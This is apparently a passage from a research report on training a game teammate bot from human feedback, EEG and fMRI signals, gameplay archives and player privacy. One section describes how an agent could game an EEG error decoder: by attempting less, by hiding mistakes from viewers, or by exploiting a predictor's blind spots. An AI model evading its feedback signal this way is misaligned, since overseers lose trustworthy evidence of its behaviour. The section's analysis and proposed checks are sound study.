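Surprise plays some part in the brain's response to errors. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report that the later positive peak seems related to awareness of an error, but may also share features with the P300, a response to rare events. They warn that researchers don't fully understand what each part of the waveform does. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the two viewers in the 2010 experiment by Iturrate and colleagues still produced a usable response when 80% of the robot's actions were errors.

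The driving study suggests that effort also affects the P3. The response was much stronger when drivers had to brake for the car ahead than when an AI system braked and they only steered. If the P3 depends on having to act, it may be weaker in a player who is just watching a bot, even if that player strongly dislikes what the bot does.

Most of these experiments can't separate error from disapproval because the researchers decided in advance which actions were wrong. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels measure how good an action was for the task and may not match the viewer's judgement. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues mention one study that is closer to what the designer needs, in which Iwane and colleagues looked for error responses when people judged a robot arm by their own criteria.

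A direct test would show players a bot doing expected and unexpected things, both welcome and unwelcome, and ask them afterwards what they thought of each. If the decoder responds as strongly to welcome surprises as to annoying ones, its output shouldn't serve as a penalty. The designer could try a first version with brilliant saves and careless own goals, which are also hard to distinguish using viewers' chat messages.

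### Avoiding the response without behaving better

An agent that loses reward whenever the decoder reports an error has an incentive to avoid those reports, which it can do by playing better or by doing very little. Xu and colleagues found that their decoder was 77% accurate when the maze agent wrongly moved to a new square but 72% accurate when it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten actions the decoder classified most accurately were wrong moves to a new square. The agent is therefore somewhat less likely to lose reward for wrongly staying still than for making a wrong move.

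The formula for the reward can make this worse. Suppose a bot waits behind cover and the decoder gives p = 0.3 for every action. With α = 0.3, the bot earns 0.06 each time, or 6 points over 100 actions. If rescuing a teammate earns 5 points and ends the attempt, the bot scores higher by waiting. In the November robot study, the highest weight produced the fewest successes and the lowest average number of collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang attribute this to excessive caution. The results varied widely, so this is uncertain, but we would expect this pattern from an agent that avoids criticism by attempting less.

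Zhuang and colleagues' penalty for nearly stopping closes off the most obvious version of this in driving. Other versions are harder to block:

- A bot could make the same mistake so regularly that viewers stop being surprised by it.
- It could make its mistakes where viewers can't see them, much as Christiano and colleagues' robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.
- Where a network predicts the brain response from the picture, the bot could seek out scenes that the network misjudges, with no person watching who might object.

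No experiment described here tested directly for any of these.

The methods from 2020 limit the danger by reducing the influence of the EEG over time. In Xu and colleagues' maze, the weight on the learned reward starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. Akinola and colleagues use the signal only to guide early exploration. Both agents end up pursuing the task reward, so they gain little by exploiting the decoder. The designer has no task reward for being a good teammate and would need an independent check, such as regularly asking players to compare clips of the old and new bots. If the decoder detects fewer errors but players don't prefer the new bot, the bot has probably learned to avoid triggering the response without behaving better.

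## Does brain activity recorded during play add anything to the moves?

In most of the EEG experiments, people watched a machine act. Players already leave a record of every button press, so recording their brain activity is worthwhile only if it reveals something the presses don't. Researchers hope it can show what a player was attending to, expecting or enjoying. For example, it might show whether someone who avoids a bridge dislikes it or expects an enemy there.

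A designer could use brain recordings to learn something about a player that nobody could work out from the game log. The recordings could also help a network learn which parts of the screen matter, even when the log already contains everything the network needs.

### Predicting brain activity from a network

Most fMRI studies of play don't try to infer anything about the player from the brain. They predict brain activity from an artificial network, in four steps:

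1. A person plays in the scanner while a computer saves the frames and button presses.
2. Researchers feed the same frames to a network and record the activity of its internal units.
3. They fit a linear formula that predicts the signal at each place in the brain from those units, allowing several seconds for blood oxygen to respond.
4. They test the formula on play that they left out of the fitting.

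Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space representations*, scanned six people for 4.5 hours each, divided equally among Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro. Their deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error to estimate the future score each action will bring, had trained without any human data. Its internal activity predicted signals in brain areas that handle vision and movement. For five of the six people, it was a better predictor than the raw pixels, the player's movements or a network that had learned to compress the images without any reward.

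The researchers also compared feature detectors in the network. In Enduro, one of the detectors that best predicted everyone's brain activity responded to cars and the sides of the road. For five of the six people, one of the worst responded to the score display. Some parietal areas were also fairly insensitive to the game's changes of weather and time of day, which alter the colours on the screen but not how people steer. Brain data might therefore help a clone ignore irrelevant parts of the picture and so avoid causal confusion, though Cross and colleagues did not train an agent this way.

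The Courtois NeuroMod project in Montreal records a few people for many hours each. *Behavioral imitation with artificial neural networks leads to personalized models of brain dynamics* (Kemtur, Paugam and colleagues, 2026) uses its recordings of four people playing the 1993 action game *Shinobi III*, with 5.4 to 7.2 hours of usable data per person. The researchers trained a separate clone of each player. On sessions left out of training, the clones predicted 62% to 68% of their own player's button combinations, while clones of the other players predicted at most 30% to 40%.

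A clone's internal activity explained up to 35% of the variation in a brain region's signal. The researchers then compared each player's own clone with the clone of the player most similar in behavior. The player's own clone predicted the signal significantly better in 6% to 37% of regions, depending on the person, so differences in how people play do show up in their brain activity.

It is less clear that these differences reflect what people like. The improvement was mainly in areas for vision, touch and movement, and was not widespread in the frontal and parietal areas involved in planning. One player moved slowly and preferred to attack from a distance, which may reflect inexperience rather than a taste for caution. That player had practised for less than 7 hours before the scans, compared with more than 26 for another.

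Momchil Tomov and colleagues looked for something closer to a player's beliefs in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023). Thirty-two people each spent just under an hour learning the rules of six games made of coloured squares by playing them. The researchers compared the players' brain activity with a program that keeps explicit hypotheses about the rules, such as which squares are dangerous, and revises them as it sees what happens. They found signs of the current hypotheses in the prefrontal cortex, and signs of revision there and in visual areas.

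### What the scanner adds to the log

The program worked out its hypotheses from the recorded play, and the networks' input is the recorded frames. The designer could therefore have used the log, without a scanner, to calculate any brain activity that they predict correctly. This result does not show that brain recordings supply the beliefs that a log omits.

Any new information about the player would have to be in the activity that the network fails to predict. That activity also contains noise from the scanner, head movements and thoughts unrelated to the game. In studies of people looking at pictures, researchers can estimate the noise by showing the same picture repeatedly. Kemtur and colleagues couldn't do this because no two stretches of play were the same, so we don't know how much of the unpredicted activity is meaningful.

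fMRI is also slow. In the *Shinobi* recordings, each brain image took 1.49 seconds, during which the researchers sampled the controller 18 times. A jump, an attack and a dodge could all fall within one image.

### Why a match doesn't imply shared goals

A network can predict a player's brain activity equally well whether or not it shares the player's goals, because players with different goals still need to know where everything is. For example, a driver who wants to hit other cars has to track them as carefully as one who wants to avoid them.

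The regression itself can't tell these goals apart. Suppose x is the value that a network gives to an action, and the formula predicts a brain signal of

ŷ = β · x

Reversing the sign of every value would make the network steer into the cars it used to avoid. The regression's predictions would stay the same, because it can reverse its weight too, and (−β) · (−x) = β · x. This is the same ambiguity as with the contrary player, whose preferences and choices were both reversed. A researcher could resolve it by finding out whether a stronger signal means that the person likes something, but that requires cases where the person's preference is already known.

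Cross and colleagues found that activity in movement-planning areas rose and fell with the network's value for the chosen action. But that value was an estimate of future game score, and a designer can make that estimate without brain recordings.

Experiments with newer models also suggest that a model's match to brain activity has little to do with goals. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested large reasoning models on brain scans of 21 people playing the coloured-square games. These are language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They predicted brain activity about ten times as well as networks trained on the games. In visual areas, their best correlations were about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best game-trained network. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the signal.

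For this comparison, the language models read a description of what the human player saw rather than playing themselves, and the researchers recorded the models' internal activity before they produced any output. Giving the models hints about the rules or removing 90% of the game's history made little difference. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match with brain activity reflects how the models represent the current state of the game, rather than planning or learning. The model that best predicted brain activity was not the one whose learning most resembled people's.

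In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared a general vision-language model with one trained further to operate software and games. The models' average correlations with brain activity were 0.047 and 0.045, not a significant difference. A more detailed analysis found differences in what the two models represented, but no one could have inferred from the average correlations alone that the models had been trained for different purposes.

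### Gaze is cheaper and has improved agents

Eye tracking needs no scanner, and researchers have already used it to train better agents. *Atari-HEAD* (2019) is a dataset of 117 hours of play by four people across 20 Atari games, with 8 million actions and 328 million gaze samples. According to *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), the game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at a comfortable 20 frames a second if the player held one down. The players therefore had time to look at everything important before acting, which the designer's players often would not have in a live match.

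The dataset's creators trained a network to predict where players would look, then used its predictions to help another network imitate their actions. This raised game performance by 115% compared with imitation without gaze. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) adds a gating network so that the agent uses gaze selectively.

The gaze network's only input is the screen, so its predictions contain no information that isn't already in the picture. They help because a clone has limited data for learning which parts of the picture matter. In the *Quake* maze, for example, a clone kept walking past the red buttons, and recordings of players looking at the buttons might have helped it learn that they mattered. Brain data might help in the same way, but they would have to help more than gaze data to justify the cost of a scanner.

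A designer can learn little from gaze about what players like. A player may watch a teammate closely because the teammate is skilful or because the teammate keeps blocking doorways. The 115% gain was in game performance, and none of the players chose between agents.

### Forecasting what people will choose

The best evidence that brain activity can reveal something people don't report comes from studies of crowdfunding and online video. In 2017, Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 people as they decided whether to fund real crowdfunding projects. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in anticipating rewards, helped forecast which projects would reach their funding goals weeks later, while the participants' choices and ratings did not. In 2020, Lester Tong and colleagues found that brain activity at the start of a video helped forecast how often and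 how long people watched it on YouTube, beyond what conventional measures could.

Researchers call this approach neuroforecasting. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* (2022) lists similar fMRI forecasts for songs, microloans, advertisements and news articles, but notes that the studies are still few and limited in scope. *Individual EEG measures of attention, memory, and motivation predict population level TV viewership* (2019) argues that brain measures are more accurate than asking people because they are less open to bias in what people report. That doesn't follow, since a measure can avoid this bias and still be hard to interpret.

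These forecasts predict what a large group will choose on average, so they provide little information about any one player. They also predict popularity, and a video can be popular because it is hard to stop watching. A designer with several finished bots could scan 30 people to forecast which would be played most, but it would probably be cheaper to release the bots to a few thousand players and count how often each is played.

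Libert and Van Hulle (2019), in *Predicting Premature Video Skipping and Viewer Interest from EEG Recordings*, also used EEG to predict whether an individual viewer would skip a film or video trailer. But software can log skips directly, so the EEG is useful only if it predicts the skip before it happens or helps explain it.

Researchers can measure activity in the nucleus accumbens during play. Cole, Yoo and Knutson (2012), in *Interactivity and Reward-Related Neural Activation during a Serious Videogame*, randomly assigned students to play a game made for cancer patients or to watch a recording of someone else's play. Starting to play strongly activated the nucleus accumbens and other reward-related areas. This was a response to playing at all, but the designer would need a response that distinguishes a good teammate from a bad one.

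### Training AI systems on brain data

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, propose using brain recordings to train AI systems directly. They see this as a form of process supervision, in which a system learns from the steps that lead to an answer as well as from the answer. A clone may press the right buttons for the wrong reasons, and the hope is that brain data would make it process the game more as a person does. For a game-playing agent, the simplest version would be to minimise

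L = L_moves + λ · L_brain

Here L_moves is the usual behaviour-cloning loss, L_brain is the error in predicting the player's brain activity from the agent's internal activity, and λ sets how much the brain data count. More ambitious ideas in the proposal include training a planning program to consider possible moves about as often as a person's brain activity suggests they did.

Because brain recordings are so noisy, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds. They also argue that brain data have to earn their place, either by containing something that behaviour can't reveal or by providing more information for the money. They compare how much information per second different methods have conveyed:

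| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 39 |
| Other observable behaviour, upper estimate | 10 |
| Electrodes inside the brain, decoding speech | up to 13.3 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 |
| fNIRS, choosing among three options | 0.08 |

Some EEG systems reach nearly 17 bits per second by having people respond to visual stimuli at a steady rate, which is of little use for training an agent. The other rates also overstate how useful brain recordings are to a designer, because they measure how well a decoder recovers words or choices that people were deliberately producing or attending to. A person choosing between two clips conveys at most one bit, but it is information about what they prefer.

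Results outside games are mixed. Speech models trained further on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories became better at tasks that depend on meaning. But when another team trained language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions, the models did not improve. Mineault and colleagues suggest there may have been too little data. They also acknowledge that human brains produce bias and cruelty as well as cooperation, so developers would have to select what to copy.

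A more basic objection to the teammate bot is that, even if brain data made it think exactly like a recorded player, it might try to get what that player wanted for themselves, such as the winning shot.

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to train AI models on brain recordings from play. The newer fMRI studies by Kemtur, Botos, Oota and their colleagues used such recordings only to evaluate networks. The closest experiment is a driving study by Zhuang and colleagues, who used drivers' EEG to shape an agent's reward but did not test whether the brain data were needed.

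Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, suggest collecting about 500 hours of well-labelled brain data before deciding whether to go further. They say nobody yet has the scaling laws needed to predict how much data training would take. The three sets of fMRI recordings described here, from Atari, *Shinobi* and the coloured-square games, total about 81 hours. None involved a human teammate, so they contain no reactions to one. The 2024 proposal recommends recording people in games that involve cooperation, such as Hanabi and *Diplomacy*. Those recordings would be more useful to the designer.

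A fair test would train four bots on the same matches. One would learn from the moves alone, another from moves and gaze, and another from moves and brain activity. The fourth, a control, would learn from the moves and time-shuffled brain recordings, since an extra training target sometimes helps a network even if it is meaningless. Players who had never been scanned would then choose which bot they wanted on their team. If they liked the control bot as much as the one trained on the real recordings, the brain data would have added nothing useful to the moves.

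## Whose play is recorded, and how does that skew the agent?

Most of the fMRI studies of play scanned between 4 and 32 people. Game archives cover many more players, but neither group is a random sample of the people who might play with the designer's bot.

### From players to training data

NitroGen is a useful case because Magne and colleagues describe how they collected their data. Each step left something out.

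| Step | What happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Playing | People played games that suit a gamepad | Most strategy and simulation games |
| Recording | Some players showed their controller on screen, a habit that began among speedrunners | Everyone who plays without an overlay |
| Publishing | 818 people put out 38,739 videos | Sessions that nobody thought worth uploading |
| Searching | The researchers searched by keyword and aimed for variety | Videos that the searches missed |
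| Filtering | Software kept stretches with input in at least half of the timesteps | 45% of the material, mostly quiet play |

The counts of people and videos describe the 71,000 hours before filtering, or about 87 hours per person. Of the 40,000 hours left after filtering, action role-playing games make up 34.9%, platformers 18.4% and action-adventure games 9.2%. Battle royale games, in which dozens of players fight to be the last one alive, make up only 4.0%. Magne and colleagues' data cover more than 1,000 games, but 15 of those games have over 1,000 hours each and together supply more than a third of the total. The 685 games with under ten hours each supply at most 12%.

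The researchers think this mix is why training on other games helped NitroGen more with a new 3D action role-playing game than with a new roguelike. They also tried to balance casual and competitive play but report the split only by genre, so it is hard to judge how well the rest of the balancing worked.

### Waiting, exploring and losing

NitroGen's activity filter can remove a lot of useful waiting. For example, if players are idle 20% of the time in busy stretches and 80% in quiet ones, and quiet stretches make up 45% of the material, dropping them cuts the idle share from 47% to 20%.

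*SCOPE* (2026), which describes a world model for first-person shooters, filtered its data more heavily. It kept only clips in which the left stick was active at least 70% of the time, then used the most intense 15% three times as often, raising their share to about 35%. This filtering is reasonable for a simulator that has to learn how the picture changes when a player moves, but a teammate trained on the same clips would probably move around too much.

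Alternatively, the designer can treat waiting as an action for the agent to learn. In *Game2Player* (2026), waits make up about 399,000 of 1.56 million training examples, or 26%. Programs and AI models produced that play, so it doesn't show when a person would wait. But the designer could label human pauses the same way.

Speedrunners usually know their route by heart, so their videos contain little searching. A clone trained mainly on them may rush through a new map without searching it. Ordinary matches can cover a map unevenly. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) reports that play on one *Bleeding Edge* map was concentrated around the players' starting points and the corridors leading out of them. The researchers divided the map into a three-dimensional grid and took one moment from each cell that any player had reached, which preserved places visited only once. Because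 this method gives a ledge that one player reached by accident as much weight as the main battlefield, it is better for teaching a bot what the map looks like than where people like to go.

Failed attempts can skew a clone whether the videos include them or leave them out. A speedrunner may abandon dozens of attempts before a good one. If only the good run is online, a clone trained on it has no examples of players continuing from behind. If the failures are online too, the clone may learn to restart as soon as something goes wrong, which would anger its teammates. NitroGen's videos average 1 hour and 50 minutes and some show a live chat, so many are probably whole sessions, though the players were playing for an audience.

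### Highlights and complete matches

Medal's clips are much more selective. Its players are on track to upload 3 billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz. The World Economic Forum's *General Intuition*, a profile of Medal's sister company, describes each clip as an "action-packed highlight". Latent Space's *World Models & General Intuition*, a podcast with the company's chief executive, presents "peak human gameplay" as an advantage.

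Clips of peak play are a poor guide to how often a tactic works. Suppose players charge alone at the enemy team 100 times and succeed 10 times. They save clips of 8 successes and 2 funny failures. The charge works 10% of the time in matches but 80% of the time in the clips, so an agent that learns from the clips will greatly overestimate how often it works.

The designer could correct for this by giving each clip a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being saved. Each saved success would count as 1.25 charges and each saved failure as 45, which restores the true rate. But finding those chances requires a random sample of play that nobody saved, and two of the saved failures would carry 90% of the weight. The podcast's notes mention another approach, in which General Intuition would turn clips into playable simulations where agents can also learn from "negative events".

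Complete matches avoid the problem because every win comes with someone else's loss. The *Esports World Model Dataset* has about 4,880 hours of individual players' views from *StarCraft II*, *Dota 2* and *Counter-Strike 2*, and often shows both sides of a match. But its players are far from typical. All of the *Dota 2* matches are professional, and 88% of the *StarCraft II* views with a known rating come from players rated 5,000 or higher. In *Counter-Strike 2*, each player's recording stops two seconds after they die, so it omits how they treat their team while waiting for the next round. The designer's archive of ordinary players' complete matches is better for this purpose than clips or professional replays.

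### Cheats, saboteurs and bots

Some of the play in an archive involves cheating. A cheat that aims automatically adds movements that no person made. With a cheat that reveals enemies through walls, the player still makes the movements, but may turn towards a hidden enemy when a replay of the match shows only a wall. An agent trained to imitate enough of this play may start aiming at walls. Deleting the matches of banned accounts removes only the cheating that the game's operator caught.

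Players who deliberately block doorways or shoot their own side are harder to find, because they may be skilled and use no cheating software. Complaints from teammates help, but people also report players who are just bad at the game. The designer would need someone to watch a sample of reported matches before deleting anything.

AI-controlled players are a newer source of contamination. PUBG has put them in some matches since 2020 without marking them. In interviews for the *Online Appendices for “Interlopers or Catalysts?”*, a supplement to the study of PUBG play time, players usually couldn't pick them out during a match, though one could from the match records afterwards. A researcher with the game's logs can therefore probably remove the bots, but one with only video may not notice them.

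The University of Florida describes these bots as slightly worse than the average player. The appendices suggest a bigger gap, since 92.5% of the 3,798 players in the study typically eliminated opponents from farther away than the bots did. In a video of one person's play, the bots appear only as opponents, so the clone learns tactics that work against weak opponents. If a match log lists the bots as players, the clone copies the bots directly.

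Bots also change how people play. Some interviewees felt more relaxed in matches with AI players and tried new weapons and tactics. George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) reports that players exposed to the bots spent 27.7% more time playing with friends, and that some who had preferred random teammates began to assist their team more often. In PUBG, a player earns an assist by damaging an opponent whom a teammate then eliminates, which may be easier against weak opponents. The designer should therefore separate matches with bots from those without, even after removing the bots' own actions.

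That may become harder as AI teammates spread. In June 2026, PUBG tested a mode in which each person plays with an AI companion against other such pairs (TechRadar's *Forget NPCs, now we have CPCs*, 2026). Matches hold up to 64 participants, including conventional bots (tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live*), so at most half can be human. PUBG still has human-only modes, which would be a cleaner source of human play.

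### Weighting players by skill

An archive that mixes beginners and experts doesn't need someone to grade every player. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate each person's skill while learning a single good policy from everyone. In its simplest form, their method assumes that person i chooses action a in situation s with probability

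π_i(a | s) = ρ_i · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i) / |A|

Here π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ_i is the person's skill. A person with ρ_i = 1 follows the best policy, and one with ρ_i = 0 acts at random. Training fits π* and the skill levels to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

The method correctly ranked five groups of online chess players by skill from their endgames, without seeing their ratings, though its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933. It also learned from six people of mixed ability who had steered a robot arm to put a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven selections of the data, it succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for ordinary cloning. With the full dataset, both succeeded 78.0% of the time. The method therefore helped most when good demonstrations were scarce, and they may not be scarce in a large archive.

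For a teammate bot, the bigger concern is that the formula doesn't account for differences in taste. Suppose 60% of players always charge at a certain gate and 40% always hold back, both for good reasons. The best fit is a policy that always charges, with a skill of 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The method therefore treats the cautious players as if they were pressing buttons at random.

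In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) allow for poor play that follows a pattern. They assume that everyone mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour in different proportions, and they train a network to tell the two apart by predicting who produced each action. In one test on simulated control tasks, the demonstrators acted well only 5% to 15% of the time, yet the resulting agent did about as well as agents trained on the good actions alone.

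Pan and colleagues can't tell from the recordings which of the two behaviours is the good one, so they have to ask an expert about at least one example. The same ambiguity arises with the contrary player. The method might help the designer find saboteurs if they all behave similarly. But it could equally separate cautious players from bold ones, and the expert's answer would then label one of two legitimate styles as bad.

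Removing weak players would also remove their examples of recovering from mistakes, which seemed to help Jelley and colleagues' agent.

### People missing from the archive

The players of one game are not typical of players in general. Industry surveys find that nearly half of American players are women, but the proportion varies greatly by genre. In 2017, Nick Yee of the research company Quantic Foundry reported that women made up 69% of fans of match-three puzzle games and 7% of fans of first-person shooters. People chose to take that survey, so the exact figures are uncertain, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Streaming probably narrows the group further, since it takes spare time, equipment and a tolerance for strangers' comments.

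The designer could give more weight to answers from under-represented people. Suppose women are 7% of 1,000 judges but 30% of the players the designer hopes to attract. Each woman's answers then count 4.3 times and each man's 0.75 times. Because the result depends heavily on the 70 women, it is only about as precise as one from 550 equally weighted judges.

Weighting also can't recover the views of people missing from the archive. The women in it are those who kept playing, and others may have left because of their teammates. The opinions of these former players are especially important for training a teammate bot, so recruiting some of them would be more useful than collecting another thousand matches from regulars.

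### Brain signals that favour some people

Brain studies have few participants, and the signal is clearer in some people than in others. Decoders failed for two of Akinola and colleagues' seven viewers, and such failures are not unusual. Carmen Vidaurre and Benjamin Blankertz wrote in 2010 that an estimated 15% to 30% of people could not control a brain-computer interface, although most of that research concerns deliberate control rather than reactions to errors.

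Hair is one reason EEG signals are clearer for some people than for others. Arnelle Etienne and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University noted in 2020 that most EEG electrodes are not designed for the coarse, curly hair common among people of African descent, and that researchers may discard the poor recordings that result. They designed electrodes that fit between braids and found that these made much better electrical contact with the scalp. Better contact should reduce noise, but it doesn't prove that decoders would work equally well for everyone.

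Unequal accuracy can reverse a group's verdict. Suppose 60% of viewers think a bot's move is a mistake and 40% approve of it. The decoder is right 60% of the time for the first group and 75% for the second. If it outputs only "error" or "no error", and the reward is 0.5 minus that output, the average is

0.6 · (−0.10) + 0.4 · (+0.25) = +0.04

The bot earns a small reward for a move that most viewers disliked. Dividing each person's signal by 2c − 1, where c is that person's decoder accuracy, corrects the average to −0.10. This correction also magnifies the noise in the weaker signals, so the designer would need many more readings from the people whose brain responses are hardest to decode.

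### When tastes are pooled

Even if an archive represents players perfectly, those players will want different things. Suppose 60% want the bot to stay close and 40% want it to scout far ahead. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons will give staying close the higher reward, and a bot that maximises this reward will always stay close, even with players who want it to scout.

A middle position can also win, depending on how consistently people answer. Suppose each player values their favourite position at 0, the middle at −0.25 and the opposite extreme at −1. The table compares players who always pick what they prefer with Boltzmann-rational players (β = 1).

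| Comparison | Consistent answers | Noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Close beats middle | 60% | 47% |
| Middle beats far | 60% | 58% |
| Close beats far | 60% | 55% |

With noisy answers, the middle position beats both alternatives even though it is nobody's favourite. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that learning from pooled comparisons implicitly ranks options by how often they beat the others on average, a rule called the Borda count. The compromise can still be reasonable, as it is here, where the average player loses 0.25 with the middle position and 0.40 if the bot always stays close. But if a bot should either guard its own flag or attack the enemy's, it does neither by standing halfway between them.

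The obvious remedy is to give the reward model information about the player. *Scouting By Reward* (2026) takes this furthest, with a separate reward model for each of five *Counter-Strike* professionals. Few ordinary players have left enough footage for that. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues published a method that instead uses one model for everyone and infers each person's type from a few comparisons, though they tested it mainly on simulated users. If there are only two types of player, and each answers in line with their type 80% of the time, the majority of five answers would identify the type correctly 94% of the time.

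However, a teammate bot has to suit several people at once. In a four-player team with one bot and three randomly matched people, the chance that all three share a taste is 0.6³ + 0.4³, or 28%. In the other 72% of teams, people will disagree about where the bot should be, even if it predicts each person's preference perfectly. The designer could match people with similar tastes, or let the team choose the bot's role before the match starts.

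## What do recordings reveal about players, and who has consented?

To suit each player's taste, the designer has to group matches by player and learn how each player differs from the others. The same information can reveal who the player is. Researchers often remove account names before using an archive. For a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Anssi Kanervisto and colleagues deleted the Xbox user IDs from recordings of *Bleeding Edge*. The licence agreement that players accepted when they first logged in covered the data collection. But someone could still recognise players by how they play, and accepting a licence in order to start a game is weak evidence of agreeing to train a bot.

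### Recognising players from their play

A record of a chess game contains little except the moves, yet the moves can be enough to identify who played them. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network on 63.7 million games from the free chess site Lichess. It works in four steps:

1. The network turns each move, described by the board before and after it, into a list of 320 numbers.
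2. It combines a player's moves in one game into a single list of 512 numbers.
3. Training makes the lists for games by the same player more alike, and those for different players less alike.
4. To name an unknown player, the software averages the lists from 100 of their games. It then looks for the known player whose own average, from another 100 games, is most similar.

The network identified the right player from 2,844 candidates 98% of the time. Much of that accuracy came from openings, which players memorise and repeat. A simple comparison of five early moves reached 93%. When the researchers removed everything before move 15, the simple method fell to about 25%, but the network still reached 86%. It was just as accurate on people whose games it had not trained on, so anyone who has the trained network could use it to identify new players. Accuracy fell to 54% among 41,184 players.

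Mistakes seem to identify people especially well. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports an earlier method that recognised 400 players with 98.3% accuracy from all their moves, and 98.9% from their blunders alone. Deleting the blunders would make players harder to recognise, but an agent trained to imitate the players needs them to learn how to recover from mistakes.

Body movement identifies people much faster. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studied 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a virtual-reality game in which people slice approaching blocks in time to music. The players had installed an add-on that posts scores and replays to a public leaderboard. Each replay records the position and angle of the headset and both hand controllers, usually 60 to 144 times a second. For each block, the researchers summarised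 these movements over the second before and the second after the cut, and added 22 facts about the block and how the player hit it. They then used this data to train a model to identify the player. The model was built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions.

Software trained on five minutes of play per person identified the right player among 55,541 in 94.33% of cases from 100 seconds of movement. Accuracy fell to 73.20% with 10 seconds of movement and 48% with two. The test recordings came from separate sessions, nearly always on different days, so the software was not just recognising where someone stood in a room.

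Some of this information is body size. Eight measurements that reflect height and arm length carry about 12 bits, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people (2¹²), but picking one person out of 55,541 takes about 16 bits. Most of the information came from how people moved. Practice also makes players easier to recognise. Accuracy was above 99.5% for those with at least 100 replays, apparently because their movements had become so consistent.

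The designer's game doesn't record height or reach, and unlike *Beat Saber* players, its players rarely face identical situations. A hundred seconds of a team shooter would therefore probably reveal less about a player than the same amount of *Beat Saber*. But the archive may hold hundreds of matches by the same person, and someone trying to identify that person could use all of them.

### Why deleting names isn't enough

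Identifying a player in the archive requires named play for comparison, and streams provide plenty. Suppose the designer replaces an account name with "Player 4817" in 300 matches. If an outsider links that player to a streamer's public broadcasts, they can identify the streamer in all 300 matches, including those the streamer never broadcast. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that their method could likewise link a person's anonymous second account to their main one.

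Players could often be identified without a neural network. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They found that knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of which could be wrong, and their dates to within two weeks was enough to single out 99% of the records. The date, map and final score of a match are probably at least as distinctive, and anyone who watched the stream knows them.

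The designer could give players a new random number in every match and replace the date with the version of the game. An outsider trying to identify a player would then have only one match at a time to examine. But the designer could no longer follow how a player changes with experience, estimate their skill, or learn their tastes. A compromise is to keep the same number for a few weeks, which preserves some of each player's history and limits how much an outsider learns by identifying a player once.

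Players can also disguise themselves by changing how they play. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual chess players' games by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, and the two halves looked as different as games by two separate people. But few players of a team game would change their habits just to avoid being identified in an archive, and the play of those who did would be less useful as evidence of what they like.

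### Age, health and mood

A recording can reveal things about a player even if nobody learns their name. Shoshannah Tekofsky and colleagues found in data from 10,416 players of the shooter *Battlefield 3* that performance and speed of play fell with age. This trend across many players doesn't establish any one player's age, since a tired 20-year-old could also play a slow match. Nair and colleagues cite a small study in which children's and adults' movements could be told apart with 66% accuracy, compared with about 50% by guessing.

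A game can reveal much more about its players when its designer sets out to collect personal information. Vivek Nair, Gonzalo Munilla Garrido and colleagues had 50 people play a virtual-reality escape-room game whose puzzles secretly measured them. Within minutes, software had inferred more than 25 facts about each player, such as height, arm span and age. Ordinary games are not designed to do this.

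Play may also contain early signs of illness. In *Sea Hero Quest*, players steer a boat through waterways. Gillian Coughlan and colleagues reported in 2019 that, against a benchmark drawn from 27,108 other players, healthy people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease took less efficient routes. The difference would not diagnose anyone, but an insurer might want this information. Players who accept a game's licence are unlikely to expect their steering to count as health data.

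Voice and chat reveal personal information more directly. A voice carries cues to age, sex and mood, and people tell their teammates that they are ill, at school or going through a divorce. Even without such statements, Robin Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model could guess facts such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments, with up to 85% accuracy on the first try. Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, said in a livestream covered in Engadget's *How to stop Twitch from training AI on your streams* (2026) that Twitch transcribes nearly all the audio on its site. Transcription can turn a streamer's offhand remark into a permanent, searchable record.

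### What brain recordings give away

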